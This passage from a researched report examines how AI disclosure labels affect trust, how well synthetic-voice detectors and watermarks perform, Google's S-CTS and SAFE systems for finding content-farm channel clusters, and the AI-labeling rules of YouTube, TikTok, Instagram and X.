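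Results for video are similar but weaker. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic without directly changing people's trust in them or their intention to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that labeling text made it seem less accurate but had little other effect. The drop was smaller among people who were first reminded that AI can write text. Labels may therefore have less effect as people get used to them.

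People can believe a label that says AI wrote a message and still find the message just as persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some got no information about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. An argument can persuade on its merits whoever wrote it, but the experiment didn't test messages that depend more on trust in their source, such as an explainer that cites an invented study.

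Only one of these experiments labeled narrators. *AI Voices and The Audiobook* (Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch, 2025) describes an online test in which 500 German audiobook listeners each heard four one-minute excerpts from either professional narrators or ElevenLabs voices. Half were told that the voice was AI, including some who were listening to a human. *Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that listeners rated the two kinds of narrator almost equally, whatever they had been told about the voice. However, they were judging a performance of fiction, where listeners don't expect the narrator to be factually accurate.

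### True videos with labels and false ones without

AI labels can reduce trust in accurate material. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which "AI-generated" labels made news headlines seem less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not the headlines were true and whether a person or AI had written them. The researchers thought people took the label to mean that nobody had supervised the work. The paper also describes a study in which listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust. That would help a careful maker of AI-narrated explainers, but a content farm can also list sources, including invented ones.

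Specialists may react more strongly than the public. In *PaperTok* (2026), researchers and other viewers watched short AI-made videos about scientific papers. After learning how they were made, 67 percent of the researchers and 36 percent of the other viewers said they trusted the videos less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust even among those who had already suspected it.

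The wording of a label also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews a study in which people understood "AI generated" as a description of how an image was made, but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that somebody wanted to mislead them. It also includes an experiment in which labels had no significant effect on accuracy, credibility or sharing, so labels don't inevitably reduce trust.

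When only some items carry a warning, people tend to find the others more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) calls this the implied truth effect and notes that it persists after researchers explain how the labels work. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites evidence that AI labels can likewise increase belief in unlabeled, misleading AI content.

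When some AI-made videos are labeled, it is reasonable for viewers to believe unlabeled videos somewhat more. Suppose 30 of 100 videos are AI-made and half of those carry a label. Of the 85 unlabeled videos, 15 are AI-made, so labeling lowers the chance that an unlabeled video is AI-made from 30 percent to about 18 percent. A viewer who assumes that no unlabeled video is AI-made will be wrong about one in six of them. If careful makers label their work and farms don't, the 15 unlabeled AI videos will also be worse than the 15 labeled ones.

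Feeds that mix human and AI work may lower trust in the human work too. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* also describes, people read Airbnb profiles. Readers trusted the profiles equally whether they believed all of them were human-written or all were AI-written. Those who believed the set was mixed had less trust in the profiles they thought were AI-written. Humans had written every profile, so the loss of trust came entirely from the readers' beliefs.

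### What people say they want

*Drowning in AI Slop* reviews research in which people generally say they want labels on all AI-generated content on social media. Their answers about synthetic voices depend on the question. The American radio company iHeartMedia, which promotes its stations as "Guaranteed Human", cites internal research in which 90 percent of consumers wanted media made by real people. In the Crowd React survey, 44 percent felt positive about AI voices in advertising and media and 26 percent felt negative.

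In the Crowd React survey, 33 percent of all respondents predicted they would feel less favorable toward a station that used AI voices. But among those who had just heard an AI voice and then learned what it was, only 20 percent thought worse of the clip, and 25 percent thought better of it. Learning that the voice was human had a larger effect, with 48 percent of that group liking the clip more and 4 percent liking it less. Human narration may therefore be worth advertising even to people who can't tell it from an AI voice.

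SSRS's *Surprise many people prefer AI audiobooks new study finds* reports a blind test with 1,005 fiction listeners in which AI productions got a higher favorability rating than human-narrated ones. Spoken, the company that made the AI productions, commissioned the study, which may have affected how the findings were presented. The AI versions also used several voices, so listeners may have preferred a full cast to a single narrator.

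Data on real behavior are scarce. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI content in the TikTok search results they studied. This may not contradict people's stated reluctance to share labeled posts. Creators had added nearly all the labels themselves, and if popular creators are more willing to disclose AI use, their popularity could hide a real loss of engagement. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect, and *Drowning in AI Slop* cites other studies in which engagement fell.

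The broadcaster Entravision gave a Los Angeles radio host an AI co-host and credited the pairing with a 75 percent rise in weekly audience among Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 in one month. Radio Ink's account includes no comparison with similar stations, so the rise could have had other causes.

### From paid tests to a real feed

Most of these studies used paid volunteers or people who chose to take part. Barrington's listeners received $5, had to play every clip to the end and were excluded if they failed any attention check. Those rules make the data cleaner but exclude distracted viewers, such as people who watch videos while cooking. Müller and Choong's players came to a website to spot fakes, and most were fairly young.

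Nearly all the experiments also measured only one session, so they can't show how responses change with repeated exposure. A person who hears the same synthetic narrator every night for a month might grow fond of the voice or tired of it, and someone who sees hundreds of labels might stop noticing them. *When more isn't better* points out the same weakness in the research behind the rules of multimedia learning.

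A platform could test labels by showing the same video with a label to a random half of its viewers and without one to the rest. If 40 percent normally finish the video and the label reduces that to 39 percent, about 37,500 viewers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, so one moderately popular video would be enough. Outside researchers can't control what YouTube shows, but they could ask volunteers to install a browser extension that adds or hides labels. This method would miss people who watch in a phone app, and volunteers who know a study is recording them may not watch as they normally do.

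## Tests of detectors for synthetic voices and channel clusters

People can hardly tell a cloned voice from a real one, so platforms and researchers use detection software. Speech detectors analyze the sound of a recording, while other systems analyze the scripts, upload times and accounts of entire channels or groups of channels. There are many public tests of speech detectors, but most of what is known about the channel systems comes from Google, which owns YouTube.

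### How software recognizes a synthetic voice

A text-to-speech system builds sound from codes or from a compressed description of speech, which leaves small regularities that a microphone recording lacks. These may appear in the highest frequencies or in how the sound changes over a few milliseconds. A detector learns them from recordings labeled "real" or "synthetic", so engineers don't have to list them.

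Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, describe a typical design. An encoder, a network that has already processed large amounts of speech, turns each short slice of the recording into 1,024 numbers. A pooling step combines the slices into one description, which includes both average values and how much they vary over time. A small classifier converts this description into p, the estimated probability that the speech is synthetic. During training, software compares p with the correct answer y (1 for synthetic, 0 for real) and adjusts the network to reduce

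loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a synthetic recording, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

A detector will learn any difference between its real and synthetic examples, including accidental ones. If every real example came from an audiobook, the detector could score well just by recognizing audiobooks. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* warns of "benchmark overfitting", in which detectors rely on quirks of a test collection that don't carry over to real conditions. To reduce this risk, Lin and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples from each speech generator and added nearly two million real recordings from other collections.

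The user of a detector has to choose a threshold for p. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of real voices and misses 9 percent of synthetic ones, and that lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes both error rates 5 percent. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, so this detector has an EER of 5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

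The EER makes detectors easy to compare, but it slightly overstates how well they would work in practice. Testers find the threshold after seeing the correct labels, while a platform has to choose one in advance. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports a pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for all 14 of its test sets. The detector XLSR Mamba had an average EER of 14.2 percent with a separate threshold for each test set and a pooled EER of 20.1 percent.

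### Scores on clean recordings

The best detectors now make few mistakes on standard tests. On the leaderboard that Dowerah and colleagues published in 2025, a detector from the company Whispeak had the lowest average equal error rate (EER), at 3.05 percent. By July 2026, Lin and colleagues had reached 1.24 percent, although they trained partly on the official training portions of some of the collections used for testing.

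ASVspoof, a series of public contests in detecting fake speech, provides one of the largest tests. The latest edition has 680,774 recordings, and the best entry had an equal error rate (the error rate when false alarms and misses are equally likely) of 2.59 percent. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report 0.14 percent for their own company's detector.

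Vendors know the answers to a public test, so a secret one is more convincing. For Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, detectors label 4,524 clips, and only Podonos knows which half is synthetic. The synthetic clips come from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce the standings of October 29, when 13 of 28 detectors got at least 95 percent of clips right. In May, only two of eight had done so. A selection shows how differently detectors behave at the thresholds their makers chose:

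| Detector | Real voices wrongly flagged | Synthetic voices missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| deetech.ai | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| AASIST (free to download) | 52.6% | 51.1% |

Podonos itself tested Hive and Reality Defender, using a program it has since retired, so those results may not describe current versions. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48 and 63 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. These scores matter to outside researchers who want to count synthetic narrators, because they may be able to afford only a free detector.

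Vendors and developers may still have some advantages even though the test's answers are secret. Vendors now run their own detectors and send in the results, and each one sees its score before deciding whether to publish it, so poor scores may never appear. The half of the test made up of real speech comes from three public collections, and some developers may have trained their detectors on those recordings. Podonos describes its test as English-only and a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The clips last 4.8 seconds on average.

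### Recordings from real platforms

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected real and fake speech of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and four other platforms, and tested 11 existing detectors on it. All 11 had equal error rates (EERs) between 40 and 50 percent on this new collection. One had an EER of 0.15 percent on the 2019 ASVspoof test and 7.25 percent on an older collection of English YouTube clips, but 49.4 percent on the new collection, which is close to chance.

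Different training material helped. Li and colleagues trained the same detector design on eight collections in turn, and the best version reached 27.65 percent. The ARCAS detector later reached 11.05 percent on the same recordings. At its normal threshold, it caught 93 percent of the 305 fake segments from TikTok but only 74 percent of the 531 from YouTube, where it also wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the real segments.

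These recordings imitate famous people, an important difference from most content farms, which use a stock voice. Li and colleagues also accepted some clips as fake because the words were out of character for the speaker, although they cross-checked those cases and dropped doubtful ones.

Selvarajan and colleagues tested ARCAS on another collection, which pairs real speech with copies that software has rebuilt from it. The results suggest that the detector's accuracy depends heavily on the source of the audio. Its EER was 0.28 percent on podcasts, 0.38 percent on audiobooks and 5.42 percent on YouTube audio. Of the 690 real recordings it wrongly flagged, 646 came from YouTube. The company recommends a second check for clips from video sites.

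Training detectors on platform audio helps when it is combined with other material. *Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gathered 254 hours of speech from four media platforms and added part of it to existing training collections. Training on the combined data gave an average equal error rate (EER) of 3.54 percent across the paper's test sets. But when Li and colleagues trained a detector on the Fake Speech Wild collection alone, its EER was 36.8 percent on their own recordings and 49.5 percent on the 2019 ASVspoof test. The four platforms were Chinese, so the detector had learned from a narrow range of languages and processing.

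### Music, compression and unfamiliar voices

Background music is common in narrated videos and makes detection harder. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a test on fakes that circulated online in 2024, found that accuracy was about 18 percent lower on clips with music, mostly because detectors missed more fakes. Clips with music may also differ from others in language or quality. Dowerah and colleagues avoided that problem by adding sounds to the same recordings, which gave these EERs for three detectors:

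| Detector | Original | With music | With room echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR+SLS | 2.0% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| TCM | 2.3% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 31.9% | 52.0% | 52.3% |

A video may well have a human narrator over AI-generated music, or the reverse. Software can separate the voice from the music, but according to *MixedTruth* (2026), working out which parts of a mixture are synthetic is much harder than separating them and running an ordinary detector on each.

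Platforms also compress the sound of every upload. Compression saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice, and that detail often contains traces of the speech generator. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that compression can remove high-frequency traces and that echo and background sound can hide fine timing.

Processing can also make a real voice look synthetic. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that detectors do substantially worse on speech compressed by a neural codec, and that one common training method makes them label more real voices as fake. The detector in *AUDDT* (2025) misclassified 82 percent of real recordings that had gone through speech enhancement. A creator who uses AI to clean up a noisy recording could therefore trigger a false alarm.

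The contest that Luong and colleagues organized comes closest to a farm's production process. Its 102,726 recordings cover English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including two regional varieties. The synthetic half comes from ten recent generators. For commercial services such as ElevenLabs and OpenAI, the organizers used stock voices. They compressed about half of the recordings and added music to about a fifth. The best team had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.1 percent, and the third-best had 8.0 percent. A well-known older detector, which the organizers used without further training, had an EER of 42.6 percent.

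Developers can train a detector for such conditions by altering its examples. Lin and colleagues gave each training example a 50 percent chance of one or two random changes, such as added music, MP3 compression or simulated room echo. This cut the pooled EER from 5.4 to 1.5 percent, more than any other change to the training. Much of the difficulty with music and compression therefore comes from training on overly clean recordings.

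Detectors are harder to prepare for new generators because nobody has examples of their output yet. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested detectors on 5,000 recordings from each of several commercial services that were absent from their training data. On speech from the company MiniMax, a detector with ordinary training was right 76 percent of the time, and one with more carefully mixed training data was right 92 percent of the time. Any published score therefore applies to generators from a particular time. Many of the free detectors that did badly in Podonos' test were trained on voices made in 2018 or earlier.

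Detection accuracy also varies by language. On the recordings from Li and colleagues, ARCAS detected 97 percent of the Spanish fakes but only 57 percent of the Portuguese ones. In another test, it wrongly flagged 22 percent of real Polish speech, compared with less than 5 percent in each of seven other languages. If an operator translates the Roman concrete video into several languages, a detector may flag only some of the versions, even though they all have the same script and pictures.

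Most tests use clips of four or five seconds, but a ten-minute narration contains 150 four-second clips. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of clips at random, it would flag at least one clip in 78 percent of human-narrated videos. A platform would therefore have to set a minimum share of flagged clips before labeling a video synthetic, which works well against random mistakes but not systematic ones. Half of the fakes that ARCAS missed in Li's collection scored 0.007 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector that scores a fake clip that low may also miss the rest of the narration.

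Computing time is a smaller obstacle. By its maker's own measurements, ARCAS would need about 25 seconds for a ten-minute video.

### Watermarks in generated speech

An audio watermark makes detection easier because the speech generator adds a faint pattern to its output. A secret key determines the pattern, and software that has the key checks for it. If a watermark has 32 bits and unmarked audio matches each bit half the time by chance, only about one unmarked recording in 4.3 billion would match all 32. Software usually has to tolerate some damage to the watermark. If it accepts up to four wrong bits, about one unmarked recording in 100,000 would pass, which is still a much lower false-alarm rate than ordinary detectors achieve on YouTube audio.

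Music and compression can also damage watermarks, so *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) tests watermarks and ordinary detectors with the same noise, compression and sound effects.

A watermark is present only if the generator adds it. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's SynthID. According to *Dream machine* (2026), it had marked more than 100 billion items by May 2026 and has been extended to OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao. That total includes images and video, so it doesn't show how many synthetic voices carry a mark. If ElevenLabs marks all its narration, a platform could identify the British voice in Davis's sleep documentaries as synthetic by its watermark.

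Other operators download speech models and run them themselves, and the developers of those models don't have to include a watermark. Five of the ten generators in the contest by Luong and colleagues are open source. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person spoke. A platform also needs the right software for each kind of watermark, which is an argument for a shared standard.

### When a flag is right

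Even a good detector produces many false alarms if most narrators are human. Suppose 100 of 1,000 narrated videos have a synthetic voice, and the detector is wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, roughly like the winner of the contest with music and compression. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic narrators and 45 of the 900 human ones. Of its 140 flags, 95 are right, or about 68 percent. In general,

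precision = rb ÷ (rb + w(1 − b))

where b is the share of videos with a synthetic voice, r is the recall and w is the share of human narrators that the detector wrongly flags. Published error rates give very different results:

| Error rates from | Recall | Humans wrongly flagged | Precision if 10% are synthetic | Precision if 2% are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 68% | 28% |
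| ARCAS, Podonos' clean clips | 100% | 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| ARCAS, YouTube clips of public figures | 74% | 1.1% | 88% | 58% |
| ARCAS, YouTube clips with rebuilt copies | 94% | 4.1% | 72% | 32% |

More than a quarter of a detector's flags on YouTube audio can therefore be wrong, even if the same detector is almost always right about clean clips. Without a count of synthetic narrators on YouTube, nobody outside the company can calculate a detector's precision there. Flags are more reliable in subjects where synthetic voices are common. If half of all narrated history videos used a synthetic voice, 95 percent of the flags in the example would be right.

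A platform can raise a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more synthetic voices. This is reasonable if a flag leads to a penalty, but a lower threshold may be better if a flag leads only to human review.

Even a correctly flagged channel may not be a content farm, since many other people use the same voices. If farms made half of the synthetic narrations in the example, only about a third of the 140 flags would be for synthetic narration from farms. A farm that hires actors to read its scripts, as Chan's company did, would normally not be flagged. To find farms, a platform has to look at how channels behave.

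### Google's Scalable Cluster Termination System

Google researchers have designed the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), which looks for groups of related channels with similar AI-made content (Mathur, Liu and colleagues, *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*).

The system first clusters accounts that probably belong to one operator or one automated script. To find them, it compares technical signals that only the platform can see, such as how accounts use the platform's programming interfaces and when account events occur.

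Next, software scores the content by converting each script into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two scripts on Roman concrete can then count as close even if they share few sentences. The software also compares features of the pictures. S-CTS treats a cluster as suspicious only if the accounts are related and the channels have similar content that appears to be AI-made. Two unrelated history channels whose owners gave the same chatbot similar instructions should therefore not form a cluster.

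A language model then rates the channels in two stages. The first stage reduces the video frames, sound and transcripts to a short written summary. It checks for templated scripts and repeated terms in titles and descriptions, and measures how fast a channel uploads and how soon after opening it posted its first video. The second stage rates the whole channel from these summaries. Because the model reads text instead of raw video, this costs much less than fully analyzing every upload.

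Google adapts the model to new kinds of slop with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small correction and leaves the original model unchanged. For a table of weights W, the adapted version is W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, then W contains 16.8 million numbers while B and A together contain about 66,000, or 0.4 percent as many, so retraining is quick. Google also has software that searches for better instructions to give the model.

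In the last step, the system acts automatically against any channel rated above a high threshold. It approves clearly acceptable channels and drops them from the process. Human reviewers get the uncertain cases.

S-CTS does not appear to depend on a speech detector. Mathur and colleagues list watermarks and provenance metadata as future additions, but say many operators use open-source models without such safeguards. They also plan to add results from outside detectors of synthetic media.

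### How accurate the ratings are

Mathur and colleagues report separate results for narration by text-to-speech, with "Racy Stories" as the example:

| Type of content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech narratives | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Text-to-speech narratives | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
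| Shock and gore | Approval | 72% | 95% |

For narratives, 95 percent of the channels that the system classified as violations were violations, and it caught 83 percent of all violations. If 400 of 1,000 channels broke the rules, the system would act against 332 of them and about 17 harmless channels. It would approve 570 harmless channels and about 43 that broke the rules, leaving roughly 38 for human reviewers.

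The paper doesn't report how many channels the researchers tested or how they established the correct answers. It labels the figures "LoRA training results", so it is unclear whether they come from channels outside the training data. Racy stories may also be easier to recognize than history or science explainers, because their subject is a clue.

If both rows for narratives describe the same channels, the figures imply that between about 30 and 53 percent of those channels broke the rules. At 20 percent, for example, the violations that the system caught and those it wrongly approved would add up to more than the total number of violations. Such a high share is plausible for clusters that already look suspicious, but not for YouTube as a whole. If 10 percent of channels broke the rules, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 65 to 84 percent.

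Mathur and colleagues also say that less than 1 percent of decisions were overturned. This is encouraging, but the figure counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and reversed, so it would leave out a wrongly removed channel whose creator gave up.

### Two abstracts with different claims

Google's research site has carried two abstracts of the S-CTS paper that make different claims. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already in use at "a major Online Video Platform" and reports that it terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months.

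The later abstract, for *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026), describes a framework for finding and sorting suspicious channels. The framework was evaluated on 16,250 weekly candidates in six categories of abuse and wrongly identified less than 0.05 percent of harmless channels. The abstract doesn't mention terminations, and the full paper by Mathur and colleagues doesn't give a count of terminated channels.

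| | Abstract with Orten as an author | Later abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the system | In use on an unnamed platform | A framework under evaluation |
| Main count | 130,000 channels terminated in six months | 16,250 candidate channels a week |
| False alarms | Not given | Less than 0.05% of harmless channels |
| Review time saved | About 83 hours, period not given | More than 1,100 hours a week |

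In the abstract that mentions removals, Google's researchers reported a large number of terminations on a working platform. The abstract doesn't name the platform, though YouTube is the obvious candidate and Fstoppers named it in its headline. It also omits how many of the channels had synthetic narrators and how many terminations were mistakes. The average cluster had 2.6 channels, far fewer than the 20 or more in networks that journalists have exposed.

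The later abstract supports a narrower claim about how well the system sorts channels Google had already picked as candidates. A false-alarm rate below 0.05 percent would mean wrongly flagging no more than about eight harmless channels a week. The system sorted 74 percent of the candidates automatically, so people would still have had to review about 4,200.

These figures can't all describe the same decisions. Terminating 130,000 channels in six months means about 5,000 a week. At a precision of 95 percent, about 250 of those would be harmless, compared with eight under the later abstract's figure. The precision figure covers only the language model's rating, and requiring channels to belong to a cluster may remove many mistakes before anyone loses a channel. Google has not published enough to check this.

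Google may have had commercial or security reasons for removing the termination figures from the later abstract, so their removal doesn't show that they were wrong. Anyone who cites the 130,000 figure should still say that it comes from an abstract by Google's own researchers and that the later abstract omits it.

### SAFE and its four agents

Some clusters escape S-CTS because their videos aren't similar enough to match, although a human investigator would notice that the channels behave alike. Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Synthetic Gap*, describe a system called SAFE, short for Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner, that is meant to automate this kind of investigation. It divides the work among four AI agents:

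- **Root agent:** It receives a suspicious group of channels, gives tasks to the other agents, checks their findings and reaches a verdict.
- **Content agent:** It looks for AI-made material, repeated scripts and violations of the platform's rules. It also looks for videos that break the spirit of a rule without matching known violations.
- **Behavior agent:** It examines devices, networks and upload times. In one example, every channel in a group has the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds.
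- **Cluster agent:** It maps the links between the channels to find out how far the operation extends.

SAFE is supposed to give evidence from each agent to explain its verdict, rather than only a score. A human investigator can then check, for example, whether the channels really uploaded at the same moment.

Nobody outside Google can tell how well SAFE works. *The Synthetic Gap* says that early use made investigations faster, but gives no figures. The planned measurements include how often the root agent agrees with a human analyst and how much time the analyst saves. Agreement would show that SAFE can imitate Google's analysts, but if they tend to mistake a certain kind of honest channel for a farm, SAFE could make the same mistake and still score well.

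Press coverage claimed more than the paper did. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, Search Engine Journal reported that the system was deployed and suggested that it might be part of Google's September 2026 search spam update. Rijo points out that the three-page paper dates from May 28 and never mentions Google Search.

Rijo also notes that SAFE's verdict applies to a whole cluster. An agency that manages channels for ten unrelated clients may use the same devices and upload schedule for all of them, so a mistake about the group could affect ten honest creators. Mathur and colleagues see the cluster requirement in S-CTS as a protection for creators, because one person experimenting with AI tools on a single channel is not the main target. But it could also spare a lone operator who posts five unchecked history videos a day. Neither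 paper describes a step that checks whether the narration is true.

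## Disclosure labels and how often they appear

Detectors make mistakes, so platforms also ask creators to declare when they have used AI. A platform may add a disclosure label because the creator declared AI use, the file contains a record of how it was made, or the platform's own software detected likely AI use. Platforms wrote most of their labeling rules with visuals in mind, so a video with a synthetic narrator over real footage can often go unlabeled without breaking the rules.

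### YouTube's rules since 2024

On March 18, 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic content made with altered or synthetic media, meaning anything a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. The policy exempted animation, beauty filters and AI-written scripts (YouTube, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, 2024). Most labels appeared only in the expanded description, which viewers had to click to see. Videos on sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections and finance also got a label on the video itself.

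In May 2026, YouTube moved the label for photorealistic AI content directly below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), it also began adding labels automatically when its software detects significant photorealistic AI use and the creator hasn't said whether they used AI. Labels for animated or unrealistic AI content still appear in the expanded description.

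The change does little for young children, because much of the AI slop recommended to them is cartoons, which creators don't have to disclose. Tubefilter (2026) reports that more than 200 experts signed an open letter asking YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, to keep AI slop out of children's recommendations.

A creator who disagrees with an automatic label can usually remove it by answering "No" to the question about AI use in YouTube Studio. The label is permanent if the creator used YouTube's own AI tools, if YouTube applied it after a manual review, or if the file contains C2PA metadata. C2PA is the main standard for provenance metadata, which is signed and records how a file was made. Under the May announcement, this metadata made the label permanent only if it showed that the content was fully AI-generated, but the current help page omits that condition.

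A content farm can falsely answer "No" when YouTube asks whether a video contains synthetic content. YouTube reserves its penalties for people who consistently fail to disclose, and may label their videos itself, remove content or suspend them from the Partner Program.

YouTube says it won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money because of a disclosure label, but viewers may react to the label themselves. Some experiments have found that labels make people slightly less willing to share a video, so a labeled video may still reach fewer people.

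### Whether a synthetic narrator needs a label

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the current help page, requires disclosure of AI content that does any of four things:

- makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't
- alters footage of a real event or place
- shows a realistic scene that never happened
- creates music that is the main focus of the video

A stock voice from a menu does none of these, whether it plays over slides, stock footage or animation, so an operator normally doesn't have to disclose it. An AI-written script is exempt because it counts as production assistance.

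Some doubt remains about whether stock narrators require disclosure, because the page's lists of examples are not exhaustive and don't mention them. In 2024, YouTube gave "synthetically generating a person's voice to narrate a video" as an example that requires disclosure. It listed this under the use of a realistic person's likeness, so it probably meant clones of real people, but the wording could also cover any humanlike narrator.

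Creators can clone their own voice for voiceovers and dubs without disclosing it, but they must disclose a clone of someone else's voice reading words that person never spoke. The page lists no exception for clones made with permission. Stock voices can also come from real actors, so in practice disclosure probably depends on whether viewers would take the voice for a particular person's.

Applied to three sample videos, the rules give these results:

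| Video | Must the maker disclose AI use? | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Roman concrete, with a stock voice, an AI-written script and stock footage of the Pantheon | No | None |
| The same video with a photorealistic AI clip of Roman workers mixing mortar | Yes, because the scene never happened | Directly below the player |
| A code-drawn explainer about chatbots, in which a clone of a famous researcher's voice gives invented advice | Yes, because a real person appears to say it | Below the player or in the expanded description |

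The last video, which puts a cloned voice over animation, is the most deceptive, but its label could be the hardest to find. YouTube puts the prominent label on photorealistic and meaningfully altered content and the less visible one on animation, and this video fits both descriptions. If the maker doesn't disclose the clone, the automatic system may miss it, because YouTube says that system looks for photorealistic AI use. Makers who clone their own voices don't need to disclose anything.

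YouTube does have notices for other kinds of synthetic sound. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube introduced labels for AI music in October. *Drowning in AI Slop* also found an "Auto-dubbed" notice in some video descriptions. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) reports that YouTube plans to extend its likeness detection to voices later. That could help the researcher in the third example, but it wouldn't identify stock narrators.

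### Rules on TikTok, Instagram and X

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Just over two thirds had explicit rules on AI content, and the others relied on their general content rules. Most platforms concentrated on disclosure and on AI content that broke existing rules. Fewer dealt with ownership or income.

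*Drowning in AI Slop* compares four large platforms as of August 2026:

| Platform | What creators must disclose | Basis for automatic labels | Where labels appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's AI tools, C2PA metadata, internal detection | Some directly visible, others in the description |
| TikTok | AI-generated or heavily edited content showing realistic scenes or people | TikTok's AI effects, C2PA metadata | Directly visible |
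| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images | Meta's AI tools, industry-standard signals | Some directly visible, others in the description |
| X | Nothing, though creators can add a label | Not stated | Directly visible |

Only Instagram's rule covers realistic synthetic sound in general. An operator who posts the first sample video on Instagram should disclose that the narration is synthetic if the voice sounds human, although the same video needs no label on YouTube. TikTok's rule covers scenes and people that look realistic, so it doesn't clearly apply to an unseen narrator.

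TikTok also accepts a caption, watermark or sticker instead of its own label. Stanusch and colleagues found that viewers who come across a post often can't see disclosures in its caption and hashtags. Instagram has an optional "AI creator" label for a whole account, which would suit a content farm, but operators have little reason to choose it.

Viewers have few ways to see less AI content. AI Directory summarizes a report by The Verge, which asked Meta, Google and TikTok whether they planned to let people filter out labeled posts. Google had nothing to share, TikTok didn't respond and Meta gave no quotable comment. Pinterest and the art site DeviantArt have settings that reduce AI content, but the reporter still saw many posts that looked AI-made. TikTok had announced a slider for AI-generated content in November 2025. Such settings depend on the platform recognizing AI content, so they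 would probably miss a stock AI voice over real footage.

Meta and YouTube have also labeled some human work as AI by mistake, according to AI Directory. YouTube lets creators correct most of these mistakes without a formal appeal. *Drowning in AI Slop* presents this as a possible solution to mislabeling and describes no equivalent on TikTok or Instagram.

### Test uploads and lost metadata

The simplest way to audit labels is to upload files known to be AI-made and count how many get labeled. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. TikTok labeled only content made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

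Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, the researchers behind *Drowning in AI Slop* used ten tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and checked for labels 24 hours after uploading them:

| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 | Labeled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
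| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

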